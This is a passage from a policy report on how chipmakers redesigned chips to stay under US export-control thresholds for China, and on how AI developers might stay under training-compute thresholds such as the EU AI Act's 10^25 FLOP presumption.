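The rule set looser limits for gaming chips, because the US was not concerned about gaming in China. A chip that its maker did not design or market for data centres was unrestricted below a TPP of 4,800, whatever its density. Above that, the exporter only had to notify the US government. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card had a TPP of about 5,300. In December 2023 Nvidia released a Chinese version, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. Nvidia cut the card's processing speed by 11% to avoid having to notify officials, perhaps because they could then refuse the export.

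### Three chips under three limits

On 9 November 2023, Patel, Nishball and Xie reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples of three new data-centre chips for China. The analysts had thought the revised rule closed every conceivable loophole. Their article describes the chips as "perfectly straddling the line" on performance and density, and the published specifications support this description.

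| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Limit it stayed just below |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | about 1,910 | 3.1 | density of 3.2 |
| L2 | about 1,540 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

All three were in the free part of the table, so Nvidia needed neither a licence nor a notification.

The important chip was the H20, which uses silicon the same size as the H100's with much of the processing capacity disabled. Disabled silicon still counts as area, so each part that Nvidia switched off lowered both the TPP and the density. As noted earlier, when a single change gets a design under two limits, the second limit makes evasion only slightly harder.

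The rule still forced a much larger cut in processing speed (TPP) than its predecessor had. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, while the H800 kept all of it. A limit of 4,800 alone would have cut the H100's TPP by 70%, and the lower tier raised the cut to 85%. Most of the additional cut therefore came from making processing speed alone enough to trigger the rule.

Because the definition no longer included link speed, Nvidia had no reason to slow the links, and the H20 has the same 900 GB/s link speed as the H100. It also has more memory of the same type, with a total memory bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 GB/s for the H100.

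### Slow to train, quick to answer

That memory made the H20 a good chip for inference, which means running a trained model to answer questions. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers set during training, from memory.

A chip serving a single user must read all of a model's weights from memory for each token it generates. For a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, that is 70 GB per token, which limits the H20 to 57 tokens a second and the H100 to 48. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, two for each weight, so the H20 performs about 8 trillion operations a second at that rate. It can perform 296 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so 97% of its processing speed is idle. The H100 has far more processing speed but reads memory more slowly. By this calculation the H20 is 19%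 faster, close to the 20% that the Institute for Progress gives and the "over 20%" in the article by Patel and colleagues.

A company that serves many users at once can read the weights once for all of them, so the arithmetic grows with the number of users while the reading stays the same. In this simplified example, the H20 reaches the limit of its processing speed at 37 users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 45. With 300 users, the H100 produces nearly seven times as many tokens as the H20. The H20 compares somewhat better in real systems, because the chip must also read stored data for each conversation, and long conversations have a lot of it.

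In training, by contrast, the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights, so processing speed is the limit and the H100 is up to 6.7 times as fast. The redesign therefore removed up to 85% of the chip's value for training models, but little or none of its value for answering questions with them. This is a real example of the two-buyer problem from the discussion of weighted indexes. Officials had written the rule to restrict training, and TPP and density were reasonable proxies for a chip's usefulness in it.

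In 2023 most specialists would have accepted that priority. Then, as the Institute for Progress describes, developers began using inference to improve their models. They had models write training data and used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. "Reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also gave better answers when they used more computation on each. As a result, chips that were good only at inference became useful for developing advanced AI.

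The rules were also inconsistent about memory. In December 2024 the United States began to require licences for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that give the H20 its speed. The requirement covered memory sold separately, but not memory packaged with a processor. The think tank suggested two ways to close this gap. Officials could restrict any data-centre chip packaged with memory that would need a licence if sold separately, which would reuse an existing threshold. Or they could add memory bandwidth as a third metric alongside TPP and density, which would be easier to adjust as the technology changed.

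### The H20 letter and its reversal

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. A securities filing by Nvidia (2025) shows that the requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed "or combination thereof". According to Fortune (2025), the controls also applied to AMD's MI308 chip.

This was close to a disjunctive rule on the two metrics that the 2023 definition had left out, with the H20's specification as the limit. Nvidia could not avoid it by adjusting one figure slightly. But officials sent it in a letter instead of publishing it as a general rule, so other companies could not look up the limit.

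The letter cited the risk that Chinese buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer, which an existing rule prohibited. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, had made the same argument shortly before the letter became public. Chinese firms had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. To comply with the rule, they would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centres, with fewer than 2,700 in each. The think tank thought this unlikely because AI companies gain a great deal from putting their chips in one place.

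Nvidia (2025) reported in May that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in that quarter before the letter arrived, and that the restriction led to a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. A chip tailored to one country's rules is hard to sell anywhere else, so part of the cost of evasion is the stock left unsold when the rules change.

The restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales again as part of a trade truce with China, as Fortune (2025) reported. In August it agreed to license sales of the chip, which had not changed since April, in return for 15% of the revenue. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying it.

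### A limit drawn around two products

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD could sell the MI325X there, in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra (2026). Both were full-strength chips that American companies also bought. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but faster memory, and its TPP is almost seven times the H20's.

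The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence for these chips. But if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, officials now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming that they will refuse it. The rule names the H200 and the MI325X as examples but doesn't give their figures, so the following results use the manufacturers' specifications.

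| Chip | TPP | Share of the 21,000 limit | Memory bandwidth | Share of the 6,500 GB/s limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | about 15,800 | 75% | 4,800 GB/s | 74% |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 99.6% | 6,000 GB/s | 92% |

AMD's chip is less than half a per cent below the limit on processing. Officials evidently chose the limits to fit two existing chips, whereas in the earlier cases a company designed a chip to fit a limit. The H200 is further below the limits only because they had to be high enough for AMD's chip.

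These limits work like an exemption, so the "and" makes them stricter. To qualify, a chip must stay under the limits on both processing speed and memory bandwidth, so a designer could not offset less of one with more of the other, as Nvidia had with the H20. Link speed has no limit, but the exporter must report it.

Chipmakers could still redesign newer chips to meet the numerical limits. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H200, has two large pieces of silicon in one package. A version with one piece would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s, both within the limits. According to the rule's summary, the easier review is therefore restricted to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.

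The volume cap also works against special versions. An exporter may ship to China no more than 50% of the total TPP that it has shipped to American customers in the same product. If Nvidia has sold 1 million of a chip at home, it can sell 500,000 to China. If it makes a version only for China, as it did with the A800, H800 and H20, it has sold none at home and the cap is zero. To export a new version, it would first have to find American buyers for a deliberately weakened chip. The cap may do more against evasion than either of the technical limits, although its stated purpose is to protect American supply.

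The 2022 rule relied on the figures in a manufacturer's manual. Now an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must check every shipment before export, though it may test a sample that it selects from each batch. The laboratory confirms the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity. The exporter must also explain any change in the chip's specification since launch. These checks guard against cheating, but they don't prevent a redesign that the exporter reports honestly.

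The testing must take place in the United States, although factories in Taiwan make most of these chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs at the same time on chips with the same performance thresholds. An H200 bound for China therefore enters the United States for testing and incurs a 25% tariff, which appears to be how the government collects the fee the president announced.

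The exporter must also certify conditions unrelated to the chip's performance, such as that no American customer will wait longer because of the sale and that the buyer will screen remote users. A November 2026 rule extends controls to remote access through data centres in other countries (summarised in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

Sales have been smaller than the policy allows. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without a public explanation. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, where the government wants companies to buy Chinese processors.

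### A month to redesign, a year or more to respond

The dates on which each step became public give a rough measure of the delays.

| Rule | Redesign | Days from rule to redesign | Next restriction | Days from redesign to restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | A800, 8 November 2022 | 32 | 17 October 2023 | 343 |
| 17 October 2023 | H20, 9 November 2023 | 23 | 9 April 2025 | 517 |

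Officials took 11 times as long as Nvidia to respond in the first round and 22 times as long in the second. The H800, released after the A800, was on the market for nearly seven months.

Even these figures may overstate how long the redesigns took. Nvidia said the A800 went into production in the third quarter (Euronews, 2022), which would be before the rule came out if it meant the calendar quarter, or by 30 October if it meant its financial quarter. The government had told Nvidia in August 2022 that the A100 and H100 would need licences, so the company had several weeks' warning. Before the 2023 revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security "engaged extensively" on the new metrics with its technical advisory committees, on which chip companies sit. Officials need that expertise, but the companies they consult are the best placed to prepare. The changes were also quick to make because disabling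 parts of a finished design takes far less time than developing a new one.

Writing a rule is slower. The agency received 43 comments on the 2022 rule, covering 78 topics, and it answered them one by one in the 2023 revision. Some companies asked for more time before rules took effect, and officials replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Chinese stockpiling did happen with memory chips. The Institute for Progress reports that news of the planned controls leaked nearly six months early and that Huawei bought a year's supply in the meantime.

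A late correction also does not undo earlier sales. The think tank estimated that China already had about 1 million H20s by the time the government acted. So a redesign that will be legal for only a year can still be well worth making for an exporter. For the same reason, a rule-maker who chooses a slightly worse metric but can change it within weeks may do better than one who spends a year finding a good one.

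### Circumvention or the intended result

Nvidia has consistently held that the government set a clear test and that its products met it. When Nellis and Lee asked how the H800 differed from the H100, the company would say only that its 800 series complied fully with the rules. That claim is legally correct, and none of the critics cited here accuses Nvidia of hiding what the Chinese versions could do.

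Critics judge the redesigns by the rule's purpose, so they call them circumvention. Patel and colleagues use the word in their article's title, and the Institute for Progress writes of Chinese firms "exploiting loopholes". Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, similarly warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit in a way that let China do AI, she would control it the very next day. Her department did not restrict the H20 during her remaining 13 months in office.

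Others thought the government wanted China to be sold weaker chips. On this view, the aim was to keep Chinese companies a step behind but still buying American products, since a complete ban would push them towards Chinese suppliers sooner. Raimondo herself said later that December that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, as long as they were not the most powerful. Howard Lutnick, her successor, defended the H20 in 2025 by arguing that Chinese developers would come to depend on American technology.

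The agency's explanations fit this view poorly for the A800 and H800. If officials had meant to allow chips that were nearly as good for training, they would not have rewritten the definition after finding some. The view is more plausible for the H20. The 2023 rule created a zone in which exporters needed no permission. Officials were then mainly worried about training, and Nvidia had given up most of that capability in the H20, which is much closer to compliance than to evasion. In 2025, officials were also concerned about inference, and the H20 had lost almost none of its capability for that.

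Since January 2026 the government has said openly that it wants to sell China good chips, but not the best ones. In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said, "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology." The release argued that the sales would strengthen the American technology industry. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 licences faster. Opponents now object to the policy itself rather than to a loophole. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* argues that developers would still use H200s to train leading models throughout 2026, so China would get chips good enough for the work the original rule was meant to prevent.

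## Ways to stay under a training-compute threshold

Nvidia could lower the H20's score by switching off parts of a finished chip. A developer can't lower a model's training compute in the same way, because the model's capability comes from that training. Heim and Koessler based much of their 2024 case for using training compute as a metric on this point. They argued that a company can deliberately do badly on a benchmark without weakening its model, but can't simply train with less compute and get the same capability.

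Scaling laws give a rough estimate of how much performance a developer loses by training with less compute. They are formulas, derived from past training runs, that predict a model's error from its training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos use one from a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla, in which error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. If a developer cut a planned run from 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to 10<sup>25</sup> to stay outside the AI Act's rules on systemic risk, the error would rise by about 18%. Pistillo and Villalobos treat a change of only 2% as a real difference.

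Heim and Koessler assume that the training method stays fixed, but each of the four routes that Pistillo and Villalobos analyse changes the method or what happens after training. The table shows how much each route would help a developer stay under the European threshold if the estimates held for models near that threshold.

| Route | Estimated effect | Training from scratch that would give the same capability |
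|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that the law leaves out | up to 15% more compute | 1.15 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% less compute | 1.25 to 4.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| Distillation and other reuse | up to about 10 times less | up to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| More compute for each answer | about 100 times less | up to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |

Most of these estimates come from much smaller models, and savings can change with scale. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a set of experiments on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. A saving measured on a small model could therefore be too low or too high for a large one.

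### Where the 15% for fine-tuning comes from

To decide when a law should start counting fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model. Errors in the Chinchilla data vary by about 1%, so they required a 2% improvement. According to the scaling law, that takes 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up to 15%. The figure comes from a formula for pre-training and was not tested in fine-tuning experiments.

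If a law ignored fine-tuning that used less than 15% of the original training compute, a developer could finish at most 15% over the threshold. Even that small excess could matter, because fine-tuning can add much more capability per operation than the original training. Pistillo and Villalobos plot three families of models whose fine-tuning used less than a tenth of the original compute and still clearly improved their test scores. They also cite a method called UL2R that greatly improved a language model on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. A general measure of error can miss gains like these, which is a problem if the regulator is worried about one narrow skill, such as help with biological weapons.

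Few developers would have crossed the 15% line in 2024 anyway. Apart from a small robotics model at about 200%, the highest fine-tuning compute Heim and Koessler knew of was about 14% of pre-training compute.

### How much distillation saves

A distilled model, or "student", often copies the probabilities its "teacher" gives to every possible next word. These contain more information than the text alone, so the student needs less training. Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation with two methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, the student copies a teacher at first but can later surpass it. In reincarnation, a developer uses an earlier model's work to speed up the training of a new one. Neither Executive Order 14110 nor the AI Act directly addresses such reuse.

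The estimate of up to 10 times less compute combines measurements of model size with measurements of training steps and compute. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, the 2018 language model BERT. A kickstarted model matched one trained from scratch in 9.6 times fewer steps. Reincarnated models matched their predecessors with 10 to 15 times less compute, but the saving fell to between 2 and 5 times when they had to surpass them.

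To combine these results, Pistillo and Villalobos assume that a model a tenth of the size needs a tenth of the compute. That is true only if both models train on the same amount of data, and developers often train small models on more data than their size requires. In the paper's most direct comparison of language models, mentioned earlier, distillation cut compute by 60%, or a factor of 2.5. A 2025 article by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind cites a much larger saving from DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capability for 3% of the compute.

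### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants a model as capable as one that would take 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train from scratch, but wants to stay under the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold. The developer already has a teacher model trained with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Ordinary distillation doesn't help if the teacher was trained with only 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, because the student can only come close to the teacher's capability. According to Epoch AI, if a developer has trained nothing above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, distillation lets it provide its existing capability with less compute but does not produce a more capable model at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

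The developer first has to get better answers from the teacher, for example by having it attempt each problem ten times and keeping the best attempt. On one maths benchmark that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, making ten times as many attempts improved results as much as using five times the training compute. With ten attempts, the teacher would perform like a 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP model, at least in maths, and the developer could train the student on the best answers.

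Training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, and generating a token takes about two per weight. Assume the student trains on 5 trillion tokens and the teacher writes half a trillion of them.

| Step | Calculation | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Train the teacher | 6 × 200 billion weights × 6.7 trillion tokens | 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| Generate the answers | 2 × 200 billion weights × 0.5 trillion tokens × 10 attempts | 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
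| Train the student | 6 × 100 billion weights × 5 trillion tokens | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |

Training the student takes 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and generating the answers it trains on brings the total to 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Both figures are well under the threshold. If the law also counted the teacher's training, the total would be 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> and the student would be covered.

The plan also depends on a full tenfold saving in compute. If the saving were only 2.5-fold, the student would need 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and would exceed the threshold by itself. Methods that let a student surpass its teacher directly might exceed it too, because with a twofold to fivefold saving they would need between 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

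Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies for reuse. The first would regulate any student whose teacher was above the threshold, but it would not cover this student because its teacher is not above the threshold. The second would divide the threshold by ten for reused models, which would lower the European threshold to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and cover the student. At the end of 2024, fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so a regulator could have kept track of them.

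### Enlarging a trained model

Model expansion means copying a trained model's weights into a larger model, so that only the added parts start untrained. The earlier example of expansion relied on a law that did not add together the compute from the two stages of training, but expansion can also reduce the total compute. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the enlarged model needed about half the usual compute, and training the small model took only 1% of the total. Counting the compute from every stage does not prevent this kind of saving.

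The largest reported saving in training compute, 76%, was on a small image-recognition model. The same method saved 39% on a version of BERT and 60% on a small GPT model. A developer would need to save 67% to bring the 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP model under the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is more than the method saved on either language model.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest setting the threshold for expanded models at half the normal one, or at a fifth to be cautious. The lower threshold assumes that every developer achieved the largest saving in compute. If the normal threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a developer who saved only 20% would be regulated at 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, even though the model would only be as capable as one trained from scratch with 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

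### Spending more on each answer

Pistillo and Villalobos find a limit to how far inference compute can replace training compute. A model's general capability usually stops improving once it uses 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per answer, which makes up for about 100 times less training compute. Maths and coding are exceptions, where 100,000 to 1 million times the normal compute per answer can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. This is probably because a program can often check a proof or code, so a model that makes a million attempts needs only one to be right.

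The cost of this route is less of an obstacle for someone who needs only one answer, such as a working way to break into a computer system. Such users are one reason to regulate these models.

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference compute into training compute. Under their formula, a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP model that used 1,000 times the normal compute per answer would count as a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model. But users often choose how long a model works on a problem, so the rule could cover a model for one customer but not for another. The regulator would also have to monitor many more models. Hundreds already exceeded 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, and any of them might cross the converted threshold in maths or coding.

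Tools raise a similar problem because they add capability after training. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which did much better on tests when it could use tools, even though its training compute was the same.

### Reasoning training

Since late 2024, developers have used reasoning training to get much more capability out of compute that counts toward the legal threshold. After pre-training, a model practises hard problems, largely through reinforcement learning, and learns to work through them at length before answering.

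Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that was probably built on it. At its highest setting, o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% against 50% on hard maths problems. The additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Similarly, the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a maths competition rose from 10% to 71% after reasoning training that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

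These comparisons are limited because OpenAI has not published compute figures for o1, and part of o1's advantage comes from using more compute on each answer. The tests also cover science and maths, where reasoning helps most. On benchmarks of this kind, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that the gain from early reasoning models was roughly equal to that from a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

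Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on pre-training and another 10% of that on reasoning training. It can truthfully report 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is under the European threshold, yet on those benchmarks the model would match one with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of pre-training alone. A law can prevent evasion by distillation by counting the teacher model's compute, but a similar fix wouldn't work here because the reported total already includes all the compute used.

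The training-compute total counts every operation equally, but developers get the most capability per operation from reasoning training. To make the total reflect a tenfold gain from 10% more compute, a regulator would have to count each operation of reasoning training 90 times. That weight would soon be out of date, because the gain per operation will probably shrink as developers use more reasoning training. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months.

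Heim and Koessler expected techniques applied after pre-training to improve models. Estimates in 2024 already equated the effect of such techniques with using 5 to 20 times the training compute, and they suggested that regulators might set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. Reasoning training alone would use up that margin. Heim and Koessler also thought such techniques were unlikely to let a model skip several generations, and that prediction has held up better. Each generation of GPT models before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times as much compute as the last, so a tenfold gain is worth about half a generation. Since all the leading companies now use reasoning training, a company that also does more pre-training can still expect an advantage over its rivals.

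Training compute is therefore still a reasonable way to find the leading models, but a fixed amount of it no longer corresponds to a fixed level of capability. Epoch AI still sees a role for the metric because it expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 defence of the metric, concedes that models like o1 could fall under a threshold and suggests counting reinforcement-learning or inference compute too. Counting reinforcement-learning compute would not help in the example above, because the total already includes it.

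Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that regulators will have more companies to monitor if more capability comes from cheaper methods. Only a few companies can afford the chips and electricity for huge pre-training runs, and a regulator can monitor those few.

### Savings that developers wanted anyway

The link speed of Nvidia's A800 chip made sense only as a response to a rule. None of the works discussed here identifies an AI model with equally clear evidence of a legal motive. Pistillo and Villalobos call their four routes "potential" loopholes, and the best-known cases of developers saving compute have commercial explanations.

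GPT-5 was the first model in OpenAI's GPT series to use less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Had the earlier trend continued, it would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. But GPT-4.5 had been a disappointment, and an analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI chose to train a smaller model and put more compute into the later stages of training. OpenAI also had no obvious legal reason to use less training compute. President Trump had revoked the executive order in January 2025, seven months before GPT-5 came out, and outside estimates already put GPT-4 above the European threshold.

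Meta's Llama 4 models come closer to the pattern that worried Pistillo and Villalobos. In April 2025 Meta released Scout and Maverick, which it had distilled from Behemoth, a much larger model that it did not release with them. Applying the formula from the worked example to Meta's published figures gives roughly 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for Behemoth, 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> for Scout and 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> for Maverick. Behemoth was therefore above the European threshold, and the two released models were below it. But Meta announced Behemoth publicly, and Epoch AI explains that developers distill models this way because smaller ones are faster and cheaper to run. Meta would have had good reason to choose the same design even without the AI Act.

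Hyperdimensional's 2024 commentary *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* explains why evading a compute threshold is hard to separate from ordinary cost-cutting. Some American banking rules apply only to banks above a certain size, but banks generally want to grow, which discourages them from staying small to avoid the rules. AI companies, by contrast, want to use less compute whatever the law says because it costs money, and a threshold gives them one more reason. Limits on chip exports also push Chinese developers to achieve more with less compute, which weakens any threshold based on compute.

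The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that nobody has evaded a threshold. The A800's link speed was public, but most public figures for training compute are outsiders' estimates, and outsiders can rarely tell why a company chose the amount it used. Companies also had little to evade until recently, since no known model had crossed the executive order's 10<sup>26</sup> threshold by the end of 2024, and the European duties began only in August 2025.

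### How fast the required compute falls

A developer can get under a threshold just by waiting, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. Estimates of how fast it falls vary widely. Epoch AI's February 2026 article gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025, reports an average of 60 across many levels of capability, though the median in the same data is 16.

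At Epoch AI's best guess for how fast training efficiency improves, developers could train the 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP model with less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after about six months. Epoch AI's full range implies a wait of three and a half to 19 months. Heim and Koessler expected such improvements to be gradual. If Epoch AI's best guess is right, a year of progress saves as much compute as the most that Pistillo and Villalobos assume distillation and other reuse can save, which is a tenfold reduction.

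The estimates are unreliable because researchers often don't know how much compute a model used, and they have especially little data on what happens after pre-training. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Naively extending that rate over a year gives an implausible improvement of more than 200 million times. Some of the measured progress may also come from distillation. If a developer trains a student model on a larger model's outputs and reports only the student's compute, the result looks like a gain in efficiency.

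A law could try to account for differences in efficiency by using "effective compute", which multiplies the compute a developer used by the efficiency of its methods. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against it for now. Calculating it requires testing the finished model on a chosen measure of performance, so the figure would not be available before training. Researchers also disagree about which measure to use.

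### Fixed and relative thresholds

Better methods allow more capable models under a fixed threshold, but growing budgets push more models over it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. They projected the world's total compute for AI, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training models for release, and divided that among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

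They also tried a relative threshold, which covers any new model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The median is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of about 6 to 35. The figure of 165 is a running total of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so comparing it with these annual counts exaggerates the difference. Based on the medians, about 48 models will pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP during 2028 itself, roughly three times as many as the relative threshold would cover that year. In 2025, the fixed threshold covered about 22 new models and the relative threshold about 14.

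Kumar and Manning checked their method against actual counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell within the predicted range. This is a weak test because they built the model using data from the same years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) offers some support. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's median of 24. Both forecasts probably undercount because they rely on the same database of notable models, which omits many lesser-known ones.

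A relative threshold, which rises with the largest training runs, would keep the number of covered models steady and make a regulator's workload easier to plan, but it does little to stop more capable models from falling below it. The compute used in the largest runs has been growing by a factor of four to five a year. If methods also become ten times as efficient each year, a model just under a relative threshold would have 40 to 50 times the effective compute of one just under it a year earlier, compared with ten times under a fixed threshold. A relative threshold therefore suits a regulator who wants to study the newest models, while a fixed one is better if the regulator thinks a particular level of capability is dangerous whoever has it.

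The width of the band also matters. GPT-5 used about a fifth of Grok 4's compute. If Grok 4 was then the largest run, a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest run would have included GPT-5. Kumar and Manning also modelled a band of about a factor of three, which would cover only 6 to 8 models a year. That band would have missed GPT-5, even though GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4.

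A developer planning a training run also needs to know where the threshold will be, and under a relative rule, the threshold depends on what its competitors do. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could fix the reference point for three months at a time. Large runs can take about that long, so a developer might still have to guess the threshold.

Heim and Koessler would let regulators adjust either kind of threshold, but they admit it is unclear whether to raise or lower it as methods improve. Lowering it makes sense because models need less compute to reach the same capability, but raising it also makes sense because more small companies and universities can build models that cross it. Hyperdimensional objects both to raising the threshold and to keeping it fixed. If it rises with the largest models, it covers only the biggest companies while others soon reach the same capability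 with less compute. If it stays fixed, it eventually covers much of the industry. Heim and Koessler recommend reviewing the threshold at least every few months and raising it if the models it covers turn out to be harmless.

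## AI laws that combine compute with other criteria

Lawmakers still use training compute, but they have combined it with other criteria. The European Union lets officials apply its stricter rules to models below the compute threshold, or exempt models above it from those rules. California, New York and Illinois add a threshold for a company's annual revenue and impose their heaviest duties only on companies that exceed both thresholds.

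### How Article 51 works

The AI Act puts extra duties on the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk". The provider must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name.

Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also does if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Exceeding the compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has high impact capabilities.

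A developer who trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP therefore avoids the presumption but may still be subject to the law. If the model matched the best ones, it would still meet the first condition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the duties apply once a model meets either condition. But a provider has to notify the Commission only when a model passes a compute threshold, so officials have to notice a model below it and show what it can do. When the guidelines came out, the Commission had also not specified which tests would measure high-impact capabilities.

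If a model exceeds the threshold, the burden of proving that it poses no systemic risk is on the provider. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That can be before training starts, because companies budget their compute in advance. In the notice, the provider may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission expects evidence such as benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. It doesn't accept safeguards as an argument, because a model that needs them still poses the risk. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

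Officials compare the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and the Commission does not treat that standard as fixed. Article 51 therefore uses a fixed threshold to trigger notification and a relative standard to settle disputes. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028. If that is right, many of those models will be far behind the most advanced ones, and their providers could all ask for exemptions. The Commission could avoid most of these requests by raising the threshold.

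The relative standard also makes some evasion less serious. The distilled model in the earlier example took 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train and performed like one trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The leading models of late 2026 use far more compute than that, so the distilled model would probably not have high-impact capabilities anyway.

### The criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act requires it to take these criteria into account:

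- the number of parameters, meaning the weights in the model;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, which officials may also infer from the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- test results, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomously it works and what tools it can use;
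- its reach in the European market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model;
- the number of registered end-users.

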